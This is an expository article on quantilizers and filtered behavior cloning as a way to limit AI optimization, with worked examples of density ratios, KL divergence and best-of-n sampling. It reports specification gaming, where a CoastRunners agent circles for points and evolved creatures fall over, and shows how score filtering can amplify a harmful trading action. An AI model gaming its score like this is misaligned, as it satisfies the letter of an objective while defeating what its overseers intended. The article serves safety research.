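# Filtered Imitation of Human Behavior as a Practical Quantilizer

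## Imitation, proxy scores and the quantilizer

A quantilizer picks actions at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by a score that its designers know to be imperfect. Filtered imitation approximates a quantilizer using ordinary machine learning. Designers record people doing a task, score the recordings, keep only the highest-scoring ones, and train a model to imitate them. The trusted distribution is then human behavior. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety), introduced quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to systems that look for the single best-scoring action.

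### Why the best-scoring action can be a bad one

Designers often specify an AI system's goal as a number, such as profit, points in a game, or a second model's rating of an answer. The rule or learned model that produces the number is the quality scorer, U. It only approximates what people want, because nobody manages to write down everything they care about.

MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, reprints the abstract in which she imagines a system tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Some of the strategies that a capable program could find make money because they cause a crash, since anyone who has bet on falling prices gains when prices collapse. A program that ranks strategies by profit alone would not rank these lower for the harm they cause, and may well rank them first. Harm that the score does not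 measure, such as the damage from a crash, is the hidden cost, c. By convention c is zero or positive, so an action's real worth, U − c, never exceeds its score, U.

For most strategies c may be close to zero, and the score may be a good enough guide to them. But suppose that one strategy in a million is both hugely profitable and ruinous. A person who chooses strategies in the usual way will almost never pick it, while a maximizer will search all million and return that one.

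*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, discusses this under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Some failures are mild. If a coach picks basketball players by height alone, the team will be slightly worse than expected, because height and skill correlate imperfectly and the tallest candidates are mostly more exceptional in height than in skill. "Extremal" failures are worse. They occur when the search goes beyond the range in which score and value were correlated. Weak optimization may give no warning of them, because the correlation breaks down only at extreme scores.

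*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several examples of such failures in practice. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never completed the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for speed grew large legs and fell over. Carey calls this specification gaming, because both got a high score by following only the letter of the rule.

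### Behavior cloning

Recordings of people at work contain many details that nobody would think to include in a score. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines that act in the world, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. A demonstration is one recorded piece of human behavior, either a single action in a context or a trajectory, which is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task.

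Behavior cloning is supervised training of a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the method to work by Pomerleau in 1988 and by Sammut and colleagues in 1992. The recipe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, is short: collect demonstrations, choose a type of model, choose a loss function that penalizes wrong predictions, and adjust the model's parameters θ to make the loss small. No score of how well the task went enters anywhere. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is

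$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where s is a situation from the data, a is what the person did in it, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gave to that action beforehand. The less likely the model thought the person's action, the larger the penalty.

This loss has a consequence that matters for everything else. Say that in some traffic situation 70 percent of drivers brake and 30 percent swerve. A model that gives braking a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. With 0.5 the loss is 0.69, with 0.9 it is 0.76, and a model that is certain of braking has an infinite loss, because some people swerved. The minimum lies exactly at the human frequencies. A perfect clone therefore makes good and bad choices in the same proportions as the people it learned from, and its average score is their average score. (Models that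 output a single number and train on squared error are another matter. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, such a model learns the mean and steers straight into it.)

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally. No ordinary group of people does, and their clones perform worse as a result. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compares clones of better and worse human operators of a robot arm. On a task called Square, with a limit of 25 seconds per attempt, a clone needed about 62 demonstrations from the worse operators to perform as well as one trained on 40 from the better operators.

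Actual clones perform only roughly at the human average. On long tasks, a clone can fall well below the people it imitates, because small errors take it into situations that no demonstrator was ever in, where its predictions get worse and lead to further errors. A clone can also outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which exaggerates the model's preference for its most likely moves. If players blunder in different ways, the most common move is often better than the typical player's. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill denoising and add two more routes, skill selection and skill generalization. Low-temperature sampling also departs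 from how people behave, and it favors common actions whether or not they are good.

### Taylor's definition

Plain imitation thus keeps the caution implicit in human behavior but gives up most of the hope of doing better than people, while maximization does the reverse. Taylor's quantilizer falls between the two. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* index lists a post of hers from 28 September 2015. Her paper *Quantilizers* appears in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, the papers of a workshop at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

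The definition needs a base distribution D, which gives each available action a probability, a score U for each action (in Taylor's version, the utility that the system expects from it), and a number p between 0 and 1. The quantilizer orders the actions from the highest score to the lowest. It goes down the list, adding up the probabilities under D, until the total reaches p. It discards everything below that point and draws one action at random from what is left, in proportion to D. The resulting distribution, Q, is

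$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/p & \text{if } a \text{ lies above the cut,} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ lies below it.} \end{cases}$$

An action that straddles the cut gets the probability still needed to bring the total to 1. Dividing by p rescales the kept actions' probabilities, which total p under D, so that they add up to 1.

"Top fraction" means a fraction of the total probability rather than of the number of actions. A tenth of the actions could carry half the probability, or almost none of it. The quantilizer samples from the actions it keeps in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution, regardless of their scores.

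*Embedded Agency* uses the example of a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely fine, even for someone who cannot be sure that any particular apple is good. Someone who searches hard for an extreme apple loses that protection.

MIRI presents the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for any action that is good enough. A known problem with satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the work, since that is one way to get a good-enough result. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this, but only if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution. If people routinely hand their work to maximizing programs, a quantilizer over human behavior will do so too.

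### Ten actions by hand

The table lists a trader's options for one day, with invented numbers. D is how often human traders choose each option, U is the profit in thousands of dollars, and the last column is the probability that the quantilizer chooses each option when p = 0.2.

| Action | D | U | Q at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the exchange with fake orders | 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Borrow heavily and bet on one stock | 0.04 | 60 | 0.20 |
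| Buy a stock after studying its accounts | 0.15 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Sell a weak holding early | 0.10 | 25 | 0 |
| Rebalance toward cheaper stocks | 0.15 | 20 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.20 | 12 | 0 |
| Leave everything as it is | 0.15 | 8 | 0 |
| Buy government bonds | 0.10 | 4 | 0 |
| Move into cash | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a rumor | 0.05 | −10 | 0 |

Going down the list, the probabilities add up to 0.01, then 0.05, then 0.20, which is the cutoff. The quantilizer keeps these three actions and divides their probabilities by 0.2, giving 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75, so it researches and buys a stock three times out of four. Its average profit is 0.05 × 100 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.75 × 30 = 39.5, compared with 16.9 for the human traders.

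It also floods the exchange with fake orders on one day in twenty, compared with one day in a hundred for the human traders. The profit column doesn't record the damage to the market or whether the trading is legal. A quantilizer can make a harmful action more likely than it was among people, as it does here, but a maximizer would take that action every day.

Changing p moves the system between the two extremes. At p = 1 no action is cut, so Q equals D and the quantilizer is an imitator, with the human average of 16.9. At p = 0.1 the cut falls inside the third action. The fake orders get a probability of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, the bet with borrowed money gets 0.4, and the third action gets the remaining 0.5, for an average of 49. At p = 0.01 or below, only the fake orders are left.

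Even then, the quantilizer differs from an unrestricted maximizer. Suppose an eleventh option would crash the market at a profit of 500, and no human trader ever takes it. Its probability under D is zero, so the quantilizer never selects it, whatever the value of p. As p approaches 0, a quantilizer maximizes only over actions that people take, though these may still include the worst things people do.

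### Density ratio and KL divergence

The simplest way to measure how far Q has moved from D is the density ratio, Q(a)/D(a), which is how many times likelier a single behavior is under Q than under the base distribution D. In the trading example at p = 0.2, the ratio is 5 for each of the three kept actions and 0 for the other seven. Carey states the general rule that a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/p times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Taylor's guarantee that expected hidden cost grows by at most a factor of 1/p depends on this cap.

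The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses all the density ratios into one number. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken under the new distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, D) = \sum_a Q(a)\,\log\frac{Q(a)}{D(a)}.$$

Suppose that clerks answer a complaint with a refund half the time and an apology half the time, while a new policy gives refunds 90 percent of the time and apologies otherwise. The density ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a refund and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for an apology. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609), or about 0.37 nats (0.53 bits with base-2 logarithms). It can be read as the average evidence per reply, for someone watching the new policy, that the replies come from that policy and not from the clerks.

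The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if Q gives positive probability to any action that has zero probability under D. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping the clerks and the new policy in the same example gives 0.51 nats.

### From a definition to a training procedure

Taylor's definition assumes that the base distribution is already available. *Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions come from. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. This is a natural choice, but nobody can write out these probabilities for driving a car or answering a letter. People can, however, collect samples from the distribution by recording human demonstrations.

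Carey describes quantilization as a procedure that ranks demonstrations and imitates the top share of them, and tries it on three simulated tasks. Someone collects N demonstrations of people doing the task, and the quality scorer gives each one a score. Only the best-scoring fraction p stays in the training set, so 1,000 demonstrations with p = 0.2 leave 200. A model then learns from those 200 by behavior cloning. After training, the model acts by sampling from what it has learned, without using the scorer or searching for high scores.

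## How keeping the best demonstrations produces a quantilizer

Suppose a firm records 1,000 trading days by the people in the table above. About 10 recordings will show fake orders, 40 a large bet with borrowed money, and 150 a stock bought after research. These 200 have the highest profits, so a filter with p = 0.2 keeps them and drops the rest. Fake orders make up 5 percent of the remaining examples, bets with borrowed money 20 percent, and researched purchases 75 percent. These are the quantilizer's probabilities from the table, and the firm can get them without writing down D.

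The general argument is just as short. Call the set of behaviors above the cut K, so that D(K) = p. A demonstration that passes the filter is a draw from D that happened to land in K, so by the definition of conditional probability it shows action a with probability D(a)/p if a is in K, and never otherwise. That is the formula for Q. Behavior cloning copies these frequencies, so the ideal clone of the kept demonstrations is the quantilizer. (Ideal here means unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. Real clones have neither.)

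Engineers already use this procedure under other names. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, lists several examples, including the common practice of fine-tuning a language model on its own best answers. He uses a pass-or-fail score and points out that the policy with the lowest cloning loss on successful attempts is the original behavior conditioned on success.

The ideal clone also has the quantilizer's cap of 1/p on the density ratio, which holds for groups of actions as well as single ones. Summing Q(a) ≤ D(a)/p over every way of committing fraud shows, without anyone having to list the frauds, that the total probability of fraud under Q is at most 1/p times the probability among people.

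Taylor's U is the utility that the system expects from an action, but in practice a scorer often sees only the outcome. The same trade makes money on one day and loses it on another, so some recordings of it pass the filter and others fail. If a share k(a) of the recordings of action a passes, the clone's target is D(a)k(a)/p. Since k(a) is at most 1, the density ratio still can't exceed 1/p, but the selection may be much weaker than this cap allows. In Russo's example, a player uses two slot machines equally, and they pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Keeping only the wins discards half the data, which allows a density ratio of 2. The actual ratios are 0.99 and 1.01, and the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005.

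### Ties and fixed thresholds

Scores are often coarse, which produces ties. Suppose reviewers rate 1,000 recordings from one to five stars, 60 get five stars and 240 get four, and the designers want the best 100. They need 40 of the 240 four-star recordings. The 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* resolves such ties by sharing the probability among the tied outcomes in proportion to the base distribution, which here means picking the 40 at random. Four-star behavior then has a density ratio of about 1.7, and five-star behavior a ratio of 10.

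Carey allows any order among ties. The cap of 10 holds regardless, but an arbitrary order can introduce an unintended preference. If the software breaks ties by upload date, and one worker uploaded the first 40 four-star recordings, those recordings, and her habits with them, get a ratio of 10, while everyone else's four-star recordings get zero.

The designers could also avoid splitting the tie. Keeping every recording with at least four stars leaves 300, so p is 0.3 and the cap is 3.3. Keeping only five-star recordings leaves 60, and the cap is 16.7. A fixed threshold determines p, but someone has to count the demonstrations that pass to find its value. The same cutoff of 90 points might pass one in five expert demonstrations but only one in a hundred novice demonstrations, so the caps would be 5 and 100.

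Reinforcement learning researchers usually call the method percentile behavior cloning. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it with a threshold b on the outcome, set so that x percent of the data remains. *Decision Transformer* (2021), which proposed the method as a baseline for its own, ranked whole episodes by their total reward but kept the top 10, 25 or 40 percent of time steps. The fraction of time steps kept can differ from the fraction of episodes kept. If the best episodes are twice as long as the average one, a tenth of the time steps comes from a twentieth of the episodes, and the cap for whole episodes is 20.

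### One filter over many contexts

So far the filter has ranked actions available in the same situation. Real collections of demonstrations cover different situations, and a score of 80 may be poor in one and outstanding in another. A single filter over the whole collection therefore keeps different fractions of the demonstrations in different situations, so the cap on the trained policy is no longer 1/p.

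Let μ(x) be how often context x occurs, D(a|x) what people do in it, and p(x) the fraction of demonstrations from x that pass. The overall p is the average of p(x) over contexts. After filtering, a kept pair of context and action has probability

$$\frac{\mu(x)\,D(a \mid x)}{p} \;=\; \frac{\mu(x)\,p(x)}{p}\;\times\;\frac{D(a \mid x)}{p(x)}.$$

The left side is 1/p times the pair's original probability, as before. On the right, the first factor is how often context x occurs in the filtered data, and the second is how often action a appears in the kept demonstrations from x. Behavior cloning learns only the second factor. The policy doesn't choose its contexts, and after deployment they occur at their original rate μ(x). So the policy's density ratio in context x is 1/p(x).

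The difference can be very large. Suppose half of 100,000 demonstrations come from easy contexts and half from hard ones, and a filter keeps 19.8 percent of the easy half and 0.2 percent of the hard half. Suppose also that a harmful action makes up 0.1 percent of what people do in hard contexts and always scores well enough to pass.

| | Easy | Hard | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
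| Kept by the filter | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmful, before filtering | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful, after filtering | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful share of what is kept | 0% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Density ratio of kept actions | about 5 | 500 | 10 |

The filter keeps 10 percent of the data overall, and someone inspecting the filtered data as a whole will find nothing odd. The harmful action makes up 0.5 percent of it, ten times its original share, which is what p = 0.1 allows. But the clone has learned to take the harmful action half the time in hard contexts. If half of its work consists of hard cases, it will take the harmful action 25 percent of the time overall, compared with 0.05 percent for people in the original data.

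The average of 1/p(x) over contexts is about 253 in this example. It is always at least 1/p, and it equals 1/p only if the filter keeps the same fraction of demonstrations in every context.

The formula is well known. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive it for policies that imitate behavior with a chosen total reward, or return. In each state, the policy multiplies the original probability of an action by the probability of that return given the action, then divides by the probability of that return in the state. This divisor corresponds to p(x). Their theorem on learning from limited data assumes that the target return has probability at least α in every state, and the bound on the loss in performance grows with 1/α. If no demonstration passes the filter in a context, p(x) is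 zero and the filtered data contains no examples of what to do there. A clone will still act in that context by extrapolating from others, and no cap applies to its actions.

Russo warns against the related mistake of assuming that the trained policy will meet the same situations that occur in successful attempts. Those attempts succeeded partly through luck, and a policy that imitates them "cannot re-create the luck."

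In practice, the fraction of answers that passes the filter varies between problems. *DART-Math* (2024) examines a dataset made by having a language model answer mathematics problems many times and keeping only the correct answers. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original set, but more than half of them dropped out, and the rest supplied only 10.5 percent of the examples. A common remedy is to sample more answers to harder problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, samples 2 answers per problem at first, then 10 for those still unsolved, then 100. This gives hard problems more weight in the training data, but it doesn't lower the density ratio on any of them. If a model gets a problem right 1 percent of the time, filtering makes correct answers 100 times as likely, whether the model made a hundred attempts or a million. If half of those correct answers are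 lucky guesses, a clone will learn to guess on half of its attempts.

Scores from robots differ less dramatically. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* reports the cutoffs for several tasks on a real robot arm. In that 2022 dataset, a score of about 0.79 marks off the top 90 percent of attempts at lifting an object and the top 70 percent at the hardest task, so a shared cutoff would give caps of 1.1 and 1.4. (The filter didn't help there anyway. Clones of the full data scored slightly higher on every task, though the differences were small compared with the spread of the results.)

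### Filtering within each context

To fix this, the filter can rank each demonstration only against others from the same context and keep the top fraction p of each group. Then p(x) = p in every context, and the cap of 1/p applies to the policy's behavior as well as to the data. In the example, the filter would keep 5,000 easy demonstrations and 5,000 hard ones. The 50 harmful demonstrations would still pass, but they would make up 1 percent of the kept hard cases instead of half.

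The drawback is that the filter now keeps 4,900 demonstrations from the hard half that fell below the original standard and discards 4,900 from the easy half that met it. A designer who set the standard because anything below it is useless may prefer a system that declines hard cases to one that does mediocre work on them. But the cap of 10 does not hold in hard contexts if the designer keeps only two in a thousand demonstrations from them.

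Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the two kinds of filter using five prompts with four answers each. Each filter selects five answers. Choosing the best answer to each prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Choosing the five best answers overall replaces the one that scored 0.6 with a second answer to the third prompt that scored 0.7. This raises the average score slightly but removes the fifth prompt from the training data.

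A language model can answer the same prompt any number of times, but recordings of humans rarely contain more than one demonstration for the same context. A driver, for example, meets a particular arrangement of cars only once. With nothing to rank that demonstration against, designers have to use approximations.

One option is to group similar contexts and filter within each group. *SOP* (2026), which trains a single robot policy on several tasks, sets a separate threshold for each task because the length of an attempt varies between them. Another option is to correct the score for difficulty. *SOP* does this too, using a method from *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025). A second model estimates how well things should go from the current situation, and the threshold applies to an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than that estimate. Neither option guarantees that the same fraction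 of demonstrations is kept in every context. A group labeled "hard" may contain a few contexts that are far harder than the rest, so the fractions can still differ within the group. Subtracting an estimate makes the average score comparable across contexts but doesn't change the spread, so contexts with more variable results will have more demonstrations above any high threshold.

A third way is to generate the missing comparisons. *Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018), a reinforcement learning method, samples N actions in each state, sorts them by estimated value, and trains the policy on the top fraction, such as the top 20 percent. If the actions came from a clone of human behavior, the same loop would filter within each context. However, it would compare actions the clone would take instead of actions people took, and the clone may not imitate people accurately.

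### Selecting at run time

If a clone can supply the candidates, designers don't need to train a second model on the winners. They can train the clone on all N demonstrations, draw several actions from it whenever it has to act, and use the one that scores highest. To get an exact quantilizer over the clone's behavior, they would draw a large sample to find the cutoff for the top fraction p in the current context, then keep drawing until an action clears it. Once the cutoff is known, this takes 1/p draws on average.

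Jermyn's forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simpler version that draws 1/p actions and returns the best. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 1/p, and it only resembles a quantilizer. With ten draws, the best one lies outside the top tenth about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and when it lies inside, it tends to come from near the very top. The cap is still the same, because the procedure can return an action only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the action's original probability. The KL divergence differs slightly, as the next section shows.

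Selection at run time happens separately in each context, so the problem of unequal fractions doesn't arise. Designers can also change p without retraining, but they have to run the scorer for every action the system takes. A filter on the training data scores only what people actually did, whereas a filter on a clone's output also scores the clone's mistakes, including some that no person would make, and picks those that happen to score well.

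### Conditioning on a high score

The remaining method trains one model on all the demonstrations, with each demonstration's score as an extra input. At run time, the designers set this input to a high value and sample once. In a comment under Jermyn's post, Marks says that making a quantilizer is trivial if the data includes scores, because one can condition on a score in the top 5 percent of those seen so far.

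In the ideal case, conditioning gives the same policy as filtering. When told that the score is in the top fraction p, a model that has learned how people act in that case gives each action its original probability times the chance that its score is in the top fraction, divided by p(x). Conditioning therefore has the same problem of unequal fractions. If the label means "top 10 percent of all demonstrations", the density ratio in the hard contexts of the example is again 500, so the label has to mean the top 10 percent for the given context.

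Conditioning has an advantage when data is limited. A filter at p = 0.1 keeps only a tenth of the demonstrations for training, while a conditioned model trains on all of them and, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues note, may learn things from low-scoring attempts that also hold for high-scoring ones. *Decision Transformer* suggests this explanation for its finding that the conditioned model beat every version of percentile cloning on most of the Atari games it tried. But the designers can also condition the model on a score that no demonstration reached. A filter set to that score would leave an empty training set, whereas the model still returns an action, and the designers can't tell from the data how that action relates to human behavior.

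Language models are often conditioned on a prompt instead of a score, which can make p extremely small without anyone choosing it. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), a note on the same forum, suggests treating a model such as GPT-3 as a quantilizer whose p is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. If a prompt appears once in a billion texts, the cap is a billion, and Carey calls the resulting guarantees very weak.

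### What the selection costs to run

Jermyn doubts that quantilizing is worth the computing power it uses. Drawing 1/p samples gives log₂(1/p) bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Ten samples give about 3.3 bits, a thousand give about 10, and a million give about 20, so each further bit requires twice as many samples. He expects that the same computing power would do more good in a larger model trained for longer.

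One of the replies under the post suggests a way around this, which is to train a student model on the filtered data. The student learns to produce what the selection would have returned, so it needs only one sample per action. Suppose that p is 0.01, that training takes 10,000 examples, and that the system will act ten million times. Selecting at run time takes a billion draws. Building the training set takes a million draws and the student then needs ten million more, so the total falls by a factor of about 90. If the examples are human demonstrations, a model trained by filtered imitation is already such a student. The factor of 1/p then applies to human labor, because people have to record a million demonstrations for the filter to keep 10,000.

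A student model reduces the compute needed to use the selection, but doesn't make the selection stronger. Jermyn also objects that a quantilizer can become more capable than the model it samples from only by becoming more dangerous, and this applies to the student too. In the same reply, the author accepts this tradeoff and argues that quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't imitate at all. The author is more worried that the training distribution may be unsafe to begin with.

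Marks suggests getting more selection from the same method by letting the model act, adding its attempts to the training data, and continuing to ask for the top few percent as the scores rise. This can make a system perform much better than the best human demonstrations, but it also replaces the base distribution at every step. If each round trains only on the top fraction p of the previous model's output, the density ratio relative to the original human distribution can reach 1/pᵏ after k rounds, or 1,000 after three rounds at 10 percent.

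## The log(1/p) divergence from ordinary human behavior

Every action that survives the filter becomes 1/p times as likely as it was among people. The KL divergence of the quantilizer from its base distribution is therefore easy to compute, because the logarithm in the average is the same for every kept action. With K again the set of actions above the cut,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, D) &= \sum_{a \in K} Q(a)\,\log\frac{D(a)/p}{D(a)} \\ &= \log\frac{1}{p}\,\sum_{a \in K} Q(a) = \log\frac{1}{p}.\end{aligned}$$

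The divergence doesn't depend on whether the score is careful, foolish, or ranks the actions backward, only on the fraction kept. Keeping the top half gives 0.69 nats (1 bit), the top tenth 2.30 nats (3.32 bits), and the top hundredth 4.61 nats (6.64 bits).

The log(1/p) formula is exact when the cut falls between two actions, as it does in the trading example with p = 0.2, where the divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats. With p = 0.1, the cut falls inside the third action, so that action's density ratio is 3.3 instead of 10, and the divergence is 1.75 nats instead of 2.30. Luck in the scores can lower the divergence much further. In Russo's slot-machine example, a filter that discards half the data changes the policy by only 0.00005 nats. So within a single context, log(1/p) is the largest divergence the filter can produce.

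When contexts vary, filtering can produce an average divergence larger than log(1/p), because the divergence in each context x depends on p(x), the fraction of behavior that passes the filter in that context. In the earlier example with easy and hard contexts, the filtered data diverges from the original by 2.30 nats, but the policy that learns from it diverges by 3.92 nats on average and by 6.21 nats in hard contexts.

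### The reverse divergence

The divergence is infinite if the two distributions are swapped. KL(D‖Q) averages the logarithm of D(a)/Q(a) over human actions, and these include the discarded actions, for which Q(a) is zero. An observer who doesn't know whether a person or the quantilizer is acting will be certain it is the person as soon as a discarded action appears. At p = 0.1, nine in ten human actions are ones the quantilizer discards.

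This infinite value is little evidence of danger, since a filter that removed only a once-in-a-billion blunder would also produce it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which bounds how differently events unfold when an imitator replaces a demonstrator, also measures the divergence with the demonstrator on the right. A finite value in that direction allows some events that only the demonstrator would cause but none that only the imitator would, so it is the useful direction for ruling out disasters. However, the filter can also remove a good habit without making KL(Q‖D) infinite. For example, if stopping to report a fault always ruins a worker's score, the filter may remove every instance of it.

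### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling with n = 1/p has the same cap as the filter but a smaller divergence. Suppose that scores vary continuously, so that ties never happen, and let F(a) be the probability that a random human action scores below a. For best-of-n to return a, one of the n draws has to produce it and the other n − 1 have to score lower. The density ratio is therefore

$$\frac{Q_n(a)}{D(a)} = n\,F(a)^{\,n-1},$$

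which is the form that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use. The ratio comes close to n only at the very top. For n = 10 it is 9.1 at the 99th percentile, 3.9 at the 90th and 0.02 at the median.

The divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log F(a) over the actions that best-of-n returns. The highest of n random percentiles is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of its logarithm is

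$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log u\;du = -\frac{1}{n}.$$

Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, D) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The table compares the two methods when both have the same cap. The top fraction p of a distribution has a mean percentile of 1 − p/2, and the best of n draws has a mean percentile of n/(n + 1).

| | Cap on density ratio | KL of filter (nats) | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Mean percentile, filter | Mean percentile, best-of-n |
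|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 50%, n = 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 75 | 67 |
| p = 10%, n = 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 95 | 91 |
| p = 1%, n = 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The filter scores higher because it never returns anything from below the cut. But best-of-n achieves a higher mean percentile at the same divergence, and Gui and colleagues show that hardly any policy can beat it. A filter with the same divergence as best-of-10, 1.40 nats, would keep the top 25 percent and could make an action at most about 4 times as likely as it is in human behavior, compared with 10 times for best-of-10. Two policies can thus have the same KL divergence while one may amplify a rare action more than twice as much as the other.

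*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n formula, which many papers on language models have treated as always exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. In the paper's counterexample, a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one better than the other. Best-of-10 returns the better answer 1,023 times in 1,024, so the divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. As n increases, the formula's value grows without limit, but the true divergence can't exceed log 2.

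The error is small when each individual output is unlikely. Beirami and colleagues bound it by 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output, so if no output has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 10 is at most 0.00018 nats. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the bound on the divergence in another way and finds that it is exact if scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score. It also bounds the reverse divergence by n − 1 − log n, or 6.70 nats for n = 10. The reverse divergence is finite because best-of-n can still return a poor action if all n draws are poor.

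### An optimizer with a few bits of output

A quantilizer with p = 2⁻ᵏ has a divergence of k bits, and it scores about as well as a perfect optimizer whose entire output is a message of k bits, plus or minus a constant number of bits. Only one half of the argument for this comparison holds for every base distribution.

If k is 10, the quantilizer samples from the top 1/1,024. The optimizer can match it with a numbered list of actions that a pseudorandom generator has sampled from D. About one entry in 1,024 belongs to the top fraction, so the optimizer can search the list for a good entry and send its number. Ten bits can number 1,024 entries, but that list might not include one from the top fraction. Thirteen bits can number 8,192, and the chance that none of them qualifies is only about 1 in 3,000. The message also needs a fixed number of bits to identify the generator and explain how to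 use the list.

For the other half, suppose the message describes a plan in some language, and the optimizer picks the best plan that ten bits can describe. If this plan has a probability of at least p under D, everything in the top fraction p scores at least as well, and so does the quantilizer's choice. This works when D consists of random strings of bits that a computer runs as programs, because any particular ten-bit string then has a probability of 1/1,024. It may not work for human behavior, because a very short program can describe a plan that no person has ever carried out, and a quantilizer over human actions would never choose that plan.

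The score can influence a quantilizer's behavior only weakly. With p = 0.1, even a brilliant and malicious scorer has only 3.32 bits with which to influence what happens. Distrust of other ways of restricting an AI's output is therefore not by itself a reason to distrust quantilizers.

How much harm or good those bits can do depends on the base distribution. If people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and half of their attempts succeed, one bit is enough, because the top half contains only successes. If the base distribution were random motor commands, and one sequence in 10³⁰ made coffee, the same result would take about 100 bits. A single bit can be catastrophic if it chooses between two messages and one of them launches a missile, while ten bits used to select among a thousand letters by ordinary clerks can produce little more than a very good letter.

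The equivalence also applies only to how well the two systems score. An optimizer with a fixed list of 1,024 samples returns the same entry every time. Suppose the highest-scoring action is a disaster with a base probability of one in a million. The list has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing it. If it does, the optimizer chooses the disaster every time, and otherwise it never does. A quantilizer with p = 1/1,024 chooses the disaster about 0.1 percent of the time, so the two risks are equal only when averaged over many possible lists.

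The quantilizer's cap on the density ratio limits how many bits the filter can remove. A probability of one in a million corresponds to 19.9 bits. A top-tenth filter can remove at most 3.3 bits, which leaves at least 16.6, or a probability of at most one in 100,000.

### Why a KL budget protects so little

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalize or limit the KL divergence from an original model, instead of filtering its outputs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the case for this, which is that an outcome that is impossible under the original model stays impossible, and very bad outcomes that were unlikely stay very unlikely. The first claim is true for any finite divergence, but whether the second is true depends heavily on the size of the divergence and how unlikely the outcome was.

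Consider again an event with a base probability q of one in a million. The cheapest way to raise its probability to α is to leave everything else in its original proportions, which costs

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}.$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates this by its first term when α is small but still much larger than q. Setting the full expression equal to 2.30 nats gives α = 0.203. A distribution with the same divergence as a top-tenth filter can therefore make the one-in-a-million event happen about 20 percent of the time.

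| Divergence (nats) | Highest probability after a filter with this divergence | Highest probability under a KL budget of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1 in 500,000 | 6.8% |
| 2.30 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 4.61 | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |

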